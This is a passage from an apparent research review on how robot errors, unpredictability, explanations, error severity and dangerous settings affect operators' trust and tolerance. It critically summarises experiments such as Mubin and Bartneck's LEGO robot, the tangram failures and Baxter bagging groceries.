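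Other experiments test whether people will continue a tedious task because a robot urges them to. Malle and colleagues mention evidence that people give in to such pressure, and attribute this to the robot's human-like manner. This may measure obedience more than tolerance, since a person could carry on out of politeness to a robot they find exasperating. A more informative experiment would compare obedience to a robot that had first behaved erratically with obedience to one that had behaved normally.

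Distance works better as a measure when the robot could hurt someone. Law and Scheutz describe a virtual-reality experiment in which pedestrians crossed a road used by autonomous cars. Participants gave the less aggressive cars higher trust ratings and kept less distance from them. But distance is of little use when the operator is far from the robot, such as outside a burning building while the robot is inside.

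None of these actions shows which kind of trust the person has lost. One operator may take over because the robot's sensor is weak and another because the robot seems to put speed before safety, but both press the same button. Law and Scheutz found that researchers were interested in trust as a social relationship but lacked objective ways to measure it.

Violette and colleagues used bets to measure how reliable people thought a robot was. Participants started with $10. Before each video, they staked $2 on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and lost the money if their choice failed. A bet on a robot that succeeds with probability p loses 2(1 − p) dollars on average, and a bet on the coin toss loses $1, so the robot is the better bet whenever p is above one half.

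Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The score combines the two answers:

$$\text{score} = \text{choice} \times \text{confidence}$$

The score is the choice, counted as +1 for the robot and −1 for the coin, multiplied by the confidence rating. Someone who bets on the robot with a confidence of 4 scores +4. If they then watch the robot fail and choose the coin with a confidence of 3, they score −3, so the failure lowered their score by seven points.

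Using real money is clearly better than asking people to imagine a risk. But no money depends on the confidence rating, so the measure is not strictly objective, although Violette and colleagues call it that. The scale also has no zero, so a hesitant person who switches from the robot to the coin moves two points, from +1 to −1, even if their opinion has barely changed. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may also choose the coin while believing that the robot will probably succeed.

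A bet on a robot's success measures what the operator predicts, not whether they will tolerate its behaviour. A rescue team might bet that its only robot will fail and still send it into a mine.

### How long can an operator leave a robot alone?

In engineering, neglect tolerance describes the robot and its controls, though some studies use the term to mean the operator's patience. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define it using two measures in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is how long, on average, the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its best performance.

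They give an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, if the robots are identical and work independently:

$$\text{number of robots} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose a search robot works acceptably for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to three other robots for 20 seconds each. The operator can therefore handle 60/20 + 1 = 4 robots.

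Suppose the robot once turned through an unplanned door, and its uneasy operator now returns after 30 seconds instead of 60. If each visit still takes 20 seconds, the formula gives 30/20 + 1 = 2.5, or two robots in practice. The robot's neglect time is still 60 seconds because its performance has not changed, so the team is half the size only because the operator is reluctant to leave the robot alone.

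The loss may be smaller if early visits are also shorter. A robot left for only 30 seconds has had less time to go wrong, and a glance at its camera might take ten seconds. The operator could then manage 30/10 + 1 = 4 robots, as before. Good displays could therefore let a cautious operator manage as many robots without becoming more tolerant.

Engineers measure neglect time in a way that separates the robot's performance from the operator's choices. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) had 13 people guide robots through simulated mazes. Once a participant stopped attending to a robot, the computer locked them out of that robot's controls for a set time while they did two-digit arithmetic or controlled a second robot. An anxious participant could not return early, so the measurement reflected what the robot could do alone.

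To measure the operator's willingness, researchers would have to remove the lock and record when people chose to return. They could then compare that time with the robot's true neglect time to see whether operators came back too early or too late. But an early return would not always indicate distrust, because an operator with a casualty nearby might sensibly set a higher acceptable level of performance, which shortens the neglect time itself.

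### Following trust from moment to moment

A single trust rating at the end of an experiment can hide a sharp drop and recovery in trust. In Guo and Yang's data, participants therefore rated their trust after each of the 100 trials. These ratings show when trust changes, but constant questions would be a nuisance in a real mission, so Guo and Yang tried to predict trust from the robot's record of successes and failures instead.

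Their model keeps two running totals, α for evidence in the robot's favour and β for evidence against it. Predicted trust is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The model estimates both amounts separately for each person, and for most people a failure adds more than a success.

For example, a person with α = 80 and β = 20 has a trust of 0.80. Guo and Yang use an illustration in which each success adds 20 to α and each failure adds 50 to β. With these values, one success raises the person's trust to 100/120, or 0.83, while one failure lowers it to 80/150, or 0.53. After 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is 0.78, and another failure lowers it only to 0.77. In the model, a single error lowers trust less when the robot has a long record.

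The predictions were fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang also found three patterns among their participants, which they called the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever. An average curve may therefore describe few operators.

The model's main weakness for research on unpredictability is that it distinguishes only between success and failure. It scores a robot that reaches its goal by a baffling route the same as one that follows the plan. The model also requires information about whether the robot succeeded, which an operator in a live mission often does not have.

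Other researchers try to estimate trust from the body. Naderi and colleagues note that signals such as heart rate and brain activity are hard to interpret. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) used participants' movements. Fourteen people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. They repeated the task 16 times with different robot movements and repeatedly chose the one they trusted more. A computer model used reaction time, head direction and similar measurements to identify the preferred movement with 84 per cent accuracy.

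This figure needs some caution because Campagna and colleagues had only 210 real comparisons. They added 630 synthetic ones, labelled according to the nearest real examples, which may have made the task easier for the model. They also predicted which of two movements a person preferred, and someone can prefer one while trusting neither.

The same body language can also have opposite meanings. One participant tended to prefer movements during which they paid more attention to the task, while another preferred movements during which they paid less. A model trained on other people could therefore mistake concentration for anxiety. A personal model would be possible for operators who work with the same robot for months, but not for visitors.

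### Do ratings and behaviour agree?

Trust ratings often agree only weakly with behaviour. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that, on average, people who reported more trust were not much more likely to depend on the system. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Ratings may therefore exaggerate how much a robot's reliability affects an operator's behaviour.

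The agreement can be stronger in some tasks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people using a computer aid to choose safe manoeuvres, trust ratings correlated with compliance at 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 35 and 45 per cent of the variation in compliance. Perhaps the link was closer because participants used one aid for one kind of decision, with little else to influence whether they followed its advice.

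Even two trust ratings can rank the same partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants worked with a partner introduced as an AI, a robot or a human. The robot had a slightly higher reliance rate than the human (0.28 against 0.22) and a higher score on Malle and Ullman's trust scale (3.87 against 3.31), but the human received a higher trust rating during the task (3.66 against 3.30). These differences are modest compared with the variation between participants. Still, a researcher who had collected only one of these measures could have reported either partner as the more trusted, depending on the measure.

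Most researchers collect only participants' ratings, so they cannot check whether those ratings match what people do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in human-like robots and virtual characters, found 46 studies that relied entirely on self-reports. Only seven others also recorded decisions or actions, and in five of those the participants never interacted with an actual robot or character.

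## Is a robot that errs unpredictably tolerated less than one that errs consistently?

Operators probably tolerate unpredictable errors less than consistent ones, at least when they can learn the consistent error and work around it. An operator can prepare for a mistake the robot always makes, but not for the same number of mistakes made at random. The evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because few experiments have separated the pattern of a robot's errors from their number.

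### Errors an operator can work around

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, varied a robot's predictability and correctness separately and measured people's patience by their behaviour. Earlier studies had also concluded that people prefer predictable robots, but Mubin and Bartneck point out that those studies relied on questionnaires, a picture of a robot or, in one case, a pet dog.

They recruited 24 students and university staff, and analysed 23 because a robot's batteries died during one session. Each participant used spoken commands to steer a small LEGO robot to four coloured rectangles. Reaching a rectangle unlocked one shot at a target, and the aim was to shoot four balls as quickly as possible. The robot appeared to understand speech, but a hidden experimenter was pressing the buttons. Everyone played one round with a robot that had a face and arms and one with a plainer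 robot, which made no difference to the results. Each participant met only one of four kinds of behaviour:

| | Correct in the end | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The robot obeyed every command. | The robot always reversed one command, such as turning right when told to turn left. |
| Unpredictable | The robot got 30 per cent of commands wrong at random, but corrected itself at once and said sorry. | The robot got 30 per cent of commands wrong at random and did not correct itself. |

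Mubin and Bartneck treated longer pauses between commands as a sign of patience. They also asked participants to judge whether two tones were the same, a tedious task presented as a way to calibrate the robot's hearing. The tones always differed, and the task went on until the participant said they matched.

With the predictable robots, participants finished the game sooner, gave fewer commands, paused longer between them and spent longer on the tones. Mubin and Bartneck conclude that people are more patient with a predictable robot.

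This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because one of the two predictable robots made no errors. A robot that gets 30 per cent of its commands wrong needs more commands to finish the course, however patient its user is. The tone task avoids this problem, but its result is borderline. Mubin and Bartneck give a p-value of 0.05, while the test statistic they report, F(1,22) = 4.04, corresponds to about 0.057.

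A fairer comparison leaves out the robots that obeyed or corrected themselves. After an error, participants waited longer before giving the next command if the robot always reversed the same command than if it erred at random (p = 0.02). This supports Mubin and Bartneck, though the two groups had only six and five people, and a pause between commands is an ambiguous sign of patience.

Even these two groups may not have faced the same number of errors. Someone who noticed that "turn left" always failed could turn right three times instead, and some participants did stop using the faulty command. Mubin and Bartneck compare this to using an appliance with one broken feature. These participants may have seemed patient because they had found a way to avoid the errors.

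Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, dealt with this problem by making the error rates equal, although they used an on-screen software agent rather than a robot. Thirty people played a game in which they shot down missiles while the agent aimed for them, and they could take over the aiming at any time. Some agents tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right, while others missed in random directions. Both types had an accurate version, which hit about 70 per cent of targets when working alone, and an inaccurate version, which hit about 30 per cent.

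Participants trusted the accurate agent more when its errors were consistent than when they were random, rating it 7.8 rather than 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 11. They also took over the aiming for less time, 5.3 seconds of each 90-second round compared with 10.6. This is good evidence about tolerance because taking over was easy and optional.

Consistency made little difference when the agent was inaccurate. The consistent and inconsistent agents both received a trust rating of about 2.2, and participants did roughly as much of the aiming with either as they had with no agent.

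A little arithmetic shows why consistency can help. Suppose an agent's aim is off by a constant distance b, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of σ. Its typical miss is then

$$\text{typical miss} = \sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

An agent with a constant error of 40 pixels and a scatter of 30 typically misses by 50 pixels. A player who learns the constant error can correct for it, which reduces the typical miss to 30 pixels. An agent with no constant error and a scatter of 50 also typically misses by 50 pixels, but the player cannot reduce that with practice.

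Participants destroyed more missiles with the accurate, consistent agent than with the accurate, random one (82 per cent against 72). They may have trusted the consistent agent because the team was doing better, rather than because they disliked surprises. The distinction matters for faults that an operator can foresee but not correct. If a search robot stops at every glass door, an operator who knows this will be less confused but still unable to get the robot through.

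### One recurring fault or several

A robot can also be unpredictable in how it fails. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested whether people mind a new failure more than a repeated one. Fifty-four people each worked with a one-armed robot called TIAGo to solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces have to fill an outline. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each of the three failures once.

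Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether the robot seemed aware of its failure. With no awareness, it carried on. With partial awareness, it apologised, said something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any fixes needed. With full awareness, it named the failure, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece itself. Every participant saw all three reactions, one after each failure.

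After the first puzzle, which had no failure, average trust was 6.66 out of 7 and perceived intelligence was 4.67 out of 5. After the first failure, they fell to 5.69 and 4.19. The table shows how repetition and awareness affected the later ratings, as odds ratios calculated from the coefficients of the statistical model. A value of 2 means the odds of a higher rating doubled.

| Comparison | Trust | Perceived intelligence |
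|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure instead of a new one, at the second failure | 1.6 (not significant) | 2.5 (borderline) |
| Partial awareness instead of none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Full awareness instead of none | 5.6 | 4.2 |

According to the abstract, repeated failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied ones did, but the results do not establish this for trust. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the trust ratio runs from about 0.5 to 4.6, so the true effect could be large, absent or reversed. The difference in perceived intelligence is barely significant in the main text, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.057 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the difference had disappeared by the third failure.

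The experiment may have been too short to show an effect. Participants could not recognise a failure as a repeat until it happened a second time, or expect it until the third. The robot's reaction also changed each time, so its behaviour was inconsistent even for participants who saw only one kind of failure. The experimenters had told everyone beforehand that the robot might make minor errors, which probably made all the failures less surprising.

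Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people blame a repeated failure on one faulty part, but take varied failures as a sign that the whole robot is unreliable. An older study of a simulated industrial plant, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), fits this idea but adds little support, because FORRT's record of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat it as a failure. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

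### When a robot notices its own failure

In the tangram experiment, the robot's awareness of its failures mattered far more than whether they varied. When it misplaced or failed to grip a piece, participants trusted it more if it had partial or full awareness than if it had none. The difference between partial and full awareness was not significant, so a robot may not need to identify exactly what went wrong to keep some of its operator's trust. But the robot apologised in both conditions, and it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the apology.

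Participants' comments suggest another reason why the robot's silence about its mistakes was harmful. One was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". A brief admission from the robot would have made clear whose mistake it was.

When the robot asked for help, some participants liked getting a clear instruction and felt more sympathetic to it, while others thought it was handing them work it should have done itself.

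Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference to either rating. Many participants thought the pause was harmless, and one called it "processing time". Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that announcing a failure may backfire if the user had barely noticed it. This is plausible, but their data do not show that it happened.

Full awareness also had an unexpected drawback. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent after a failure if it had fully explained the previous one than if it had ignored it. Perhaps people expect a robot that diagnoses itself well not to fail again.

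### Surprises that are not errors

In all these experiments, the surprising behaviour was also wrong. Lyons and colleagues, in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed a planned path and then left it, which was not necessarily an error. Trust still fell when the robot left the path, as did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. People also held the robot more responsible for what happened and the human less responsible.

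After each search, the videos showed the robot and its human partner discussing what had happened. Lyons and colleagues compared four versions of the robot's explanation. Trust fell least when the robot said why it had left the path and referred to what it had detected around it. If the robot in a burnt building turns off through a side door, saying "I detected a hole in the floor" should therefore preserve more trust than only reporting the turn.

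Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested how much it matters whether the robot turns out to be right, which the videos had left open. In a virtual military setting, 82 participants each followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter was due to drop supplies. The robot took the planned route over a bridge in a training mission, but in the real mission it left that route before the river was in view. It did so silently for half of the participants, and told the others that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. The team then either arrived two minutes early or found quicksand in the riverbed and missed the drop.

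Participants rated the robot less trustworthy after the silent turn, but not after the explained one. Just after the turn, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. By the end, the difference had shrunk to 0.8 points, and the mission's outcome mattered more. Participants whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed.

These results show that a surprise can reduce trust before anything has gone wrong, and that a good outcome can restore it. They also show a limit to explanations, since failure lowered the ratings by about as much whether or not the robot had explained itself. The final ratings did not differ significantly between a robot that had said nothing and succeeded and one that had explained its choice and failed.

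The explanation also kept trust steady in the group whose robot was leading them to quicksand. It made the turn easier to accept but gave participants no way to check whether the turn was wise. Operators would be better off with an explanation they could verify, such as a picture of the dry riverbed.

The explaining robot also gave spoken updates throughout, so people may have responded to its voice as well as its reasons. Kox and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the updates made no difference in the training mission, when everything went to plan. A more serious limitation for research on tolerance is that participants had to follow the robot wherever it went. They reported trusting the silent robot less, but the study could not test whether they would have stopped it.

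When Webb and colleagues had a robot decline a command, an explanation did not stop their 38 participants' trust from falling at first, but it helped that trust recover later. A refusal may be harder to accept than a detour because it directly overrides the user's request.

Kox and colleagues also endorse two precautions that Lyons and colleagues proposed. The robot could ask permission before doing something unplanned, or the team could agree in advance when the robot may act on its own. Asking permission would be safer if there is time and the radio link works. An advance agreement would suit a search robot that loses contact inside a building. For example, the team could agree that the robot may leave its route to avoid an unsafe floor.

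### When people like unpredictability

Unpredictability may also make a robot seem more lifelike. Mubin and Bartneck's participants rated the unpredictable robots as somewhat more human-like, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). An earlier study that used a picture of a robot and a written description found the same tendency. A robot that does not always obey may seem to have a mind of its own.

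In the LEGO experiment, people rated the unpredictable robots as more human-like but treated them more impatiently.

Mubin and Bartneck also cite research in which AIBO owners enjoyed the robot dog's unpredictability and people playing a competitive game were more engaged when the robot was unpredictable. They think the robot's role explains the difference. Their own robot was a tool, and participants "simply wanted the robot to do as told". People may be charmed when a companion ignores a command, and they get bored playing against an opponent whose every move is obvious.

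It is harder to say how much unpredictability people will tolerate from a robot teammate, because they expect more initiative from it than from a tool but also depend on what it does. In the supply mission, participants did not lose trust in a robot that chose its own route, as long as it told them why. They seem to have wanted an explanation more than strict obedience.

A robot's role could plausibly affect how well people tolerate its unpredictability, but these studies cannot confirm this because they also used different robots, tasks and measures. Mubin and Bartneck planned to vary the robot's role in later work. A proper test would give people the same unpredictable robot and introduce it to some as a tool and to others as a companion or an opponent.

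A recent driving experiment suggests that role is not the whole explanation. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car while a robot car tried to merge into their lane. Each person faced three versions of the robot car, 20 times each. One was easy to read and tended to give way, and drivers increasingly took advantage of this by refusing to let it in. Another was deliberately unpredictable, which kept drivers cautious and willing to yield.

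The unpredictable car was therefore effective at getting drivers to yield, but its median ratings for trust and comfort were both 2 on seven-point scales, compared with 5 for the predictable car. A third version, which switched between the two styles, got drivers to yield about as often as the unpredictable car and received a trust rating of 3.

The unpredictable car was also pushier, so some of the drivers' dislike may have come from losing out when it pushed in, not from being unable to foresee when it would do so. Mun and colleagues simulated a car that was pushy but predictable, and it failed to make the simulated drivers yield. But they had programmed those drivers to become cautious when uncertain, so the result is weak evidence about how real people behave and doesn't show what they dislike.

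The consequences of a surprise may explain these differences better than the robot's role does. When an AIBO ignores a command, its owner loses nothing and may be amused. A wrong turn by the LEGO robot wastes a few seconds of a timed game, and a car that moves unexpectedly could cause a crash.

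## How much do the severity of an error and the danger of the setting matter?

According to two of Hobbs and Li's five conditions, operators accept more unpredictable behaviour when the robot's errors are not severe and when the setting is not threatening. But people call an error "severe" for at least four reasons, and many experiments vary several of them at once.

### Four meanings of severity

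An error can be severe in several ways. Suppose a search robot swings its arm beside a casualty and knocks over a shelf. The harm done is a broken shelf, but the harm risked is much greater because the arm could have hit the casualty. The error also disrupts the task if the operator has to stop and clear the debris, and it makes the robot look incompetent if a working robot should never swing its arm like that. A near miss can risk serious harm while doing very little, and a robot that freezes for a minute disrupts the search without hurting anyone.

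People seem to give a lot of weight to the harm an error might do to them. In *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure*, Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017) report that participants rated falling drinking glasses as a more severe robot failure than a falling laptop, although the researchers had expected people to judge failures by the cost of the damage. Participants apparently gave this rating because of the breaking glass nearby. An operator outside a building might therefore take a wild swing of the robot's arm less seriously than a casualty beside the robot would.

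When nobody is at risk, disruption and apparent incompetence matter more. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' tangram experiment, the 36 participants who had seen three different failures ranked a misplaced piece and a failed grip as about equally severe, and both as clearly worse than a 15-second freeze. One participant said the failed grip made the robot "look like it was broken". Another worried that a misplaced piece could cause trouble later in the puzzle. The freeze still bothered some people, including one who found the wait awkward.

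Participants also tended to rank the same failure as less severe if the robot noticed and corrected it.

Trust was lower after failures that participants ranked as severe. It was also lower when the previous failure had been mild. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that this is because a mild failure leaves people expecting a fairly dependable robot, so a severe one shocks them more. This is plausible, but the statistical test did not show that the previous failure mattered more when the current one was severe.

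### When is it worth stepping in?

A simple calculation shows why severity should affect tolerance. Let p be the chance that a surprising action ends in failure, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of stepping in. The operator should let the robot continue if

$$p \times L < c$$

Suppose the chance of failure is 5 per cent and stepping in takes one minute. If a failure would delay the work by ten minutes, the expected delay is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, so the operator should let the robot carry on. If a failure would delay the work by 100 minutes, the expected delay is five minutes, and the operator should step in.

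The break-even chance of failure is c/L, where L is the time lost if a failure occurs. If c is one minute, the operator can accept up to a 10 per cent chance of failure when the loss is ten minutes, but only 1 per cent when it is 100 minutes.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the rule assumes that stepping in always prevents the loss and never does any harm beyond a minute's delay. If the robot left the corridor to avoid a hole that the operator cannot see, sending it back could do far more harm than that. No one can sensibly convert a casualty's life into minutes, but the operator still has to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against a certain delay.

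In this rule, L is the harm risked by what the robot is doing now. Most experiments on severity instead measure how people react to an error that has already happened. A past error should affect the next decision only if it changes the operator's estimate of p, L or c. For example, if a clumsy but harmless error raises the estimated chance of failure from 5 to 12 per cent, the expected loss in the ten-minute case rises to 1.2 minutes, which makes stepping in worthwhile.

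### Spoiled groceries and a flying potato

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University tested how people react to damage and physical threat from a real robot. Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, had 64 people stand across a table from Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot larger than most people, while it bagged groceries. It handled eleven items and failed with three of them:

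- **Needing help:** the robot twice failed to pick up a small cereal box, and the participant could help by putting the box in or under its gripper.
- **Damaging property:** the robot either crunched a bag of crisps or pushed the whole grocery bag onto the floor.
- **Threatening the person:** the robot either threw a foam potato past the participant's shoulder or waved a cereal box close to them.

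Half of the participants saw the failures in this order and the other half saw them in reverse. Some could therefore help before they had seen any damage or threat, and others only afterwards. Helping is a useful sign of tolerance here because participants had to reach into the robot's workspace to do it.

Of the 32 people who had not yet seen the worse failures, 26 helped the robot (81.3 per cent), compared with 19 of the 32 who had (59.4 per cent). Morales and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.0497), but they tested only for a fall in helping. A test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.10. The second group had also watched the robot for longer before it needed help, so boredom could account for some of the drop.

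This comparison shows what happens after people have seen bad failures, but not whether worse failures do more harm. The best comparison for that question is within the group that saw the damage first. Twelve of the 16 people who had seen the crushed crisps helped, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the whole bag fall. The difference was large and in the expected direction, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

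Some ratings did vary with the amount of damage. On ten-point scales, people who saw the crisps crushed rated the robot's predictability at 6.44, compared with 5.41 for those who saw the bag fall. They also thought they could rely on it more to do its job (6.52 against 5.31). But overall trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A robot that sweeps everything off the table also looks less competent than one that grips a bag too hard, so it is unclear whether people were reacting to the damage or to the clumsiness.

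The effect of physical threat is even harder to assess because every participant experienced at least one threat, the thrown potato or the waved box. The two had similar effects on trust and feelings of safety, so the experiment can't show how much frightening people reduces their tolerance of a robot. Of the 64 participants, 53 visibly moved away. One who was reluctant to help afterwards was "ready to dodge any more projectiles".

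Participants may also have felt safer than they would at work. Nearly half did not believe the failures were accidental, and many of these participants thought the failures were part of the experiment. One said they had assumed university research would be safe.

*Failure Is an Option* (Morales Garza, 2018), a thesis on this experiment, lists the severity and recency of failures among the strongest influences on reported trust. The later paper more cautiously calls its statistics informative rather than conclusive. This caution is justified because the order of the failures had little effect on most ratings and none on whether people found robots trustworthy.

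### Large and small errors, early and late

Researchers can use more dangerous errors in online stories than they could stage in a laboratory. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *A matter of consequences*, asked people to imagine living with Jace, a cartoon-like household robot. They analysed data from 154 participants, who each saw Jace carry out ten tasks in an interactive storyboard. Jace made no errors in one version, and in the other four it made errors only in the first three and last three tasks.

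An earlier group of participants had rated how serious the errors' consequences were. The big errors included charging a phone in a toaster, leaving the owner's hamster outside in the cold and bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol. The small ones included choosing the wrong puzzle piece and leaving a drink out of reach. The first and second sets of errors could each be big or small.

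A fire then broke out in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, fight it alone or with Jace, or leave with Jace and call the fire brigade. Their choices depended significantly on which version they had seen (p = 0.001). Those who had seen no errors were more likely than expected to leave the fire to Jace. Those who had seen six big errors were more likely to fight it alone and less likely to fight it with Jace.

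This is good evidence that a record of serious errors reduces trust, at least in a story, but it does not show that people were responding to the harm. A robot that puts a phone in a toaster also shows very poor judgement, and another of the big errors, telling a visitor the owner's secret, was as much a breach of confidence as a failure of skill. Calling the fire brigade is sensible however good the robot is, so choosing it reveals little about trust.

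Rossi and colleagues conclude that severe errors do the most damage when they come early, but the storyboard offers little support for this. Only the two versions that mixed big and small errors could test it, and choices in both did not differ significantly from chance.

Most of the support comes from a second study, in which six people each visited a house six times over three weeks and spent time with a real robot, Care-O-bot 4. For three of them, the robot made big errors on the first day, such as revealing personal information to a visitor and apparently leaving the gas on. For the other three, it made them on the last day. When an alarm then signalled a fire in the garage, all three people who had seen the late errors were willing to involve the robot, and none of those who had seen the early errors were.

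The split was as extreme as possible, but with only three people in each group, chance alone would produce a split this extreme, in either direction, about one time in ten. The study is more useful as a warning about asking people for their opinions. When the robot asked participants whether it had made any errors, they said it had not, although they later rated its errors as serious. Rossi and colleagues think participants may have been reluctant to criticise the robot to its face.

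Other research has found mixed effects of an error's timing. Morales and colleagues describe work by Desai and colleagues in which late errors did more damage to trust ratings given at the end of a session, whereas early errors did more damage to ratings given throughout. These results are compatible, because a recent error is fresh in people's minds when they fill in a final questionnaire, while an early one can depress trust for the rest of the session.

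Guo and Yang's model of trust cannot explain why final ratings would depend on the order of successes and failures, because the final trust it predicts depends only on how many of each there were. For an operator who may have to intervene at any point, trust during the mission matters more than a rating at the end.

### Clumsy failures and fluent mistakes

In the betting experiment by Violette and colleagues, failing to pick up an empty bottle counted against the robot more than throwing away a useful object, even though throwing away the object does more harm. The table shows how much the robot arm's score for perceived reliability, which runs from −5 to +5, changed after people watched it try to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Some participants saw only a failure, while others saw the same failure followed at once by a success.

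| What the robot did first | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without managing to pick it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

For comparison, the score rose by 1.31 among people who saw the robot succeed straight away.

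Participants judged the robot most harshly when it seemed physically unable to do the job. When it smoothly did the wrong thing, it still showed that it could grip and move objects. One participant who saw it throw away the stapler believed in its abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item". The stapler and the thermos also ended up in the right place, which may be why participants held those errors against the robot less than the error with the marker.

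The evidence for this ranking is weak. Violette and colleagues had planned three statistical tests, and running several makes a false positive more likely. The difference between the five failures had a p-value of 0.034 before they corrected for this and a q-value of 0.068 after, above their threshold of 0.05. The gap between the failed grasp and the freeze is also small compared with the uncertainty in each average, so it is unclear which is worse.

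The thermos result needs particular caution because 42 per cent of viewers took that mistake for a success, which may partly explain why the robot kept its reputation.

Success restored confidence quickly, without any apology or explanation from the robot. After their first video, all participants watched two more in which the robot succeeded, and 95 per cent then bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Violette and colleagues slightly overstate the recovery when they say that failures do not matter if the robot eventually succeeds. After the two extra successes, people whose first video had shown only a failure gave the robot an average score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. The first group had also seen one fewer success, so the failure may not explain the whole gap.

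These results seem to conflict with those of the tangram experiment, in which people thought a freeze was mild and a misplaced piece was severe. But the tangram robot finished its move after the freeze, whereas the robot arm returned to its resting position without finishing. The tangram players also had to deal with a misplaced piece, while the people watching the videos had nothing to fix. What happens after an error, and who has to fix it, may therefore matter more than whether the robot froze or made a wrong choice.

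### Does a safe setting make people more tolerant?

The danger of a setting is separate from the severity of an error, because a robot can make the same wrong turn in a safe place or a dangerous one. Danger usually raises L in the calculation above, so operators should tolerate less in a dangerous setting.

But danger can also raise c. Suppose taking over from the robot means sending a firefighter into smoke, and the team considers this as bad as losing ten minutes. With a possible loss of 100 minutes, the acceptable chance of failure rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The sled driver in a storm is in the same position, relying on the dogs because every alternative is worse. Hobbs and Li's condition is reasonable when stepping in is quick and safe, but it can fail in the emergencies for which people build rescue robots.

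Separating the effects of severity and danger requires an experiment in which the robot makes the same error in safe and dangerous settings. Morales and colleagues wrote in 2019 that little was known about how people respond to physical risk from failing robots, because such risk is hard to simulate convincingly. Brooks avoided this difficulty by asking people to read about a robot vacuum cleaner or a self-driving taxi that had failed, and varied the risk of the situation separately from the severity of the failure. Both affected readers' reactions, but the readers were judging what happened to a fictional character.

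Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, varied danger in a more immersive way. They had 118 students look for threats with a robot partner, travelling through a simulated city ahead of a convoy and stopping at 24 scenes. The safest had new buildings and mostly calm people, while the most dangerous had broken windows, smoke or abandoned packages, and people who looked ready to riot. At each stop, the robot reported whether the area was safe or threatening, and the students rated their confidence in its assessment and their willingness to act on its advice.

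On five-point scales, the students' average rating of the threat rose from 1.55 in the safest scenes to 3.54 in the most dangerous, and their anxiety rose from 1.59 to 2.63. But danger by itself had only a small effect on trust, and students who felt more anxious did not trust the robot noticeably less. Whether the robot's assessment matched the scene had a much larger effect. Trust was about 4 out of 5 when it matched and about 2.5 when it did not.

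A robot that calls a smoke-filled street safe is surprising, so the experiment is somewhat relevant to unpredictability. Its results suggest that a setting affects trust mainly by changing what people expect the robot to report. However, the two most extreme mismatches, a "safe" report in a very dangerous scene and a "threat" report in a very safe one, each occurred in only one of the 24 scenes. The results for these mismatches may therefore depend on the details of those two streets.

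The students also never learned whether the robot was right, and they could not stop it. Lin and colleagues measured whether people believed a surprising report, not whether they would forgive a known error or let a robot continue after a surprising action.

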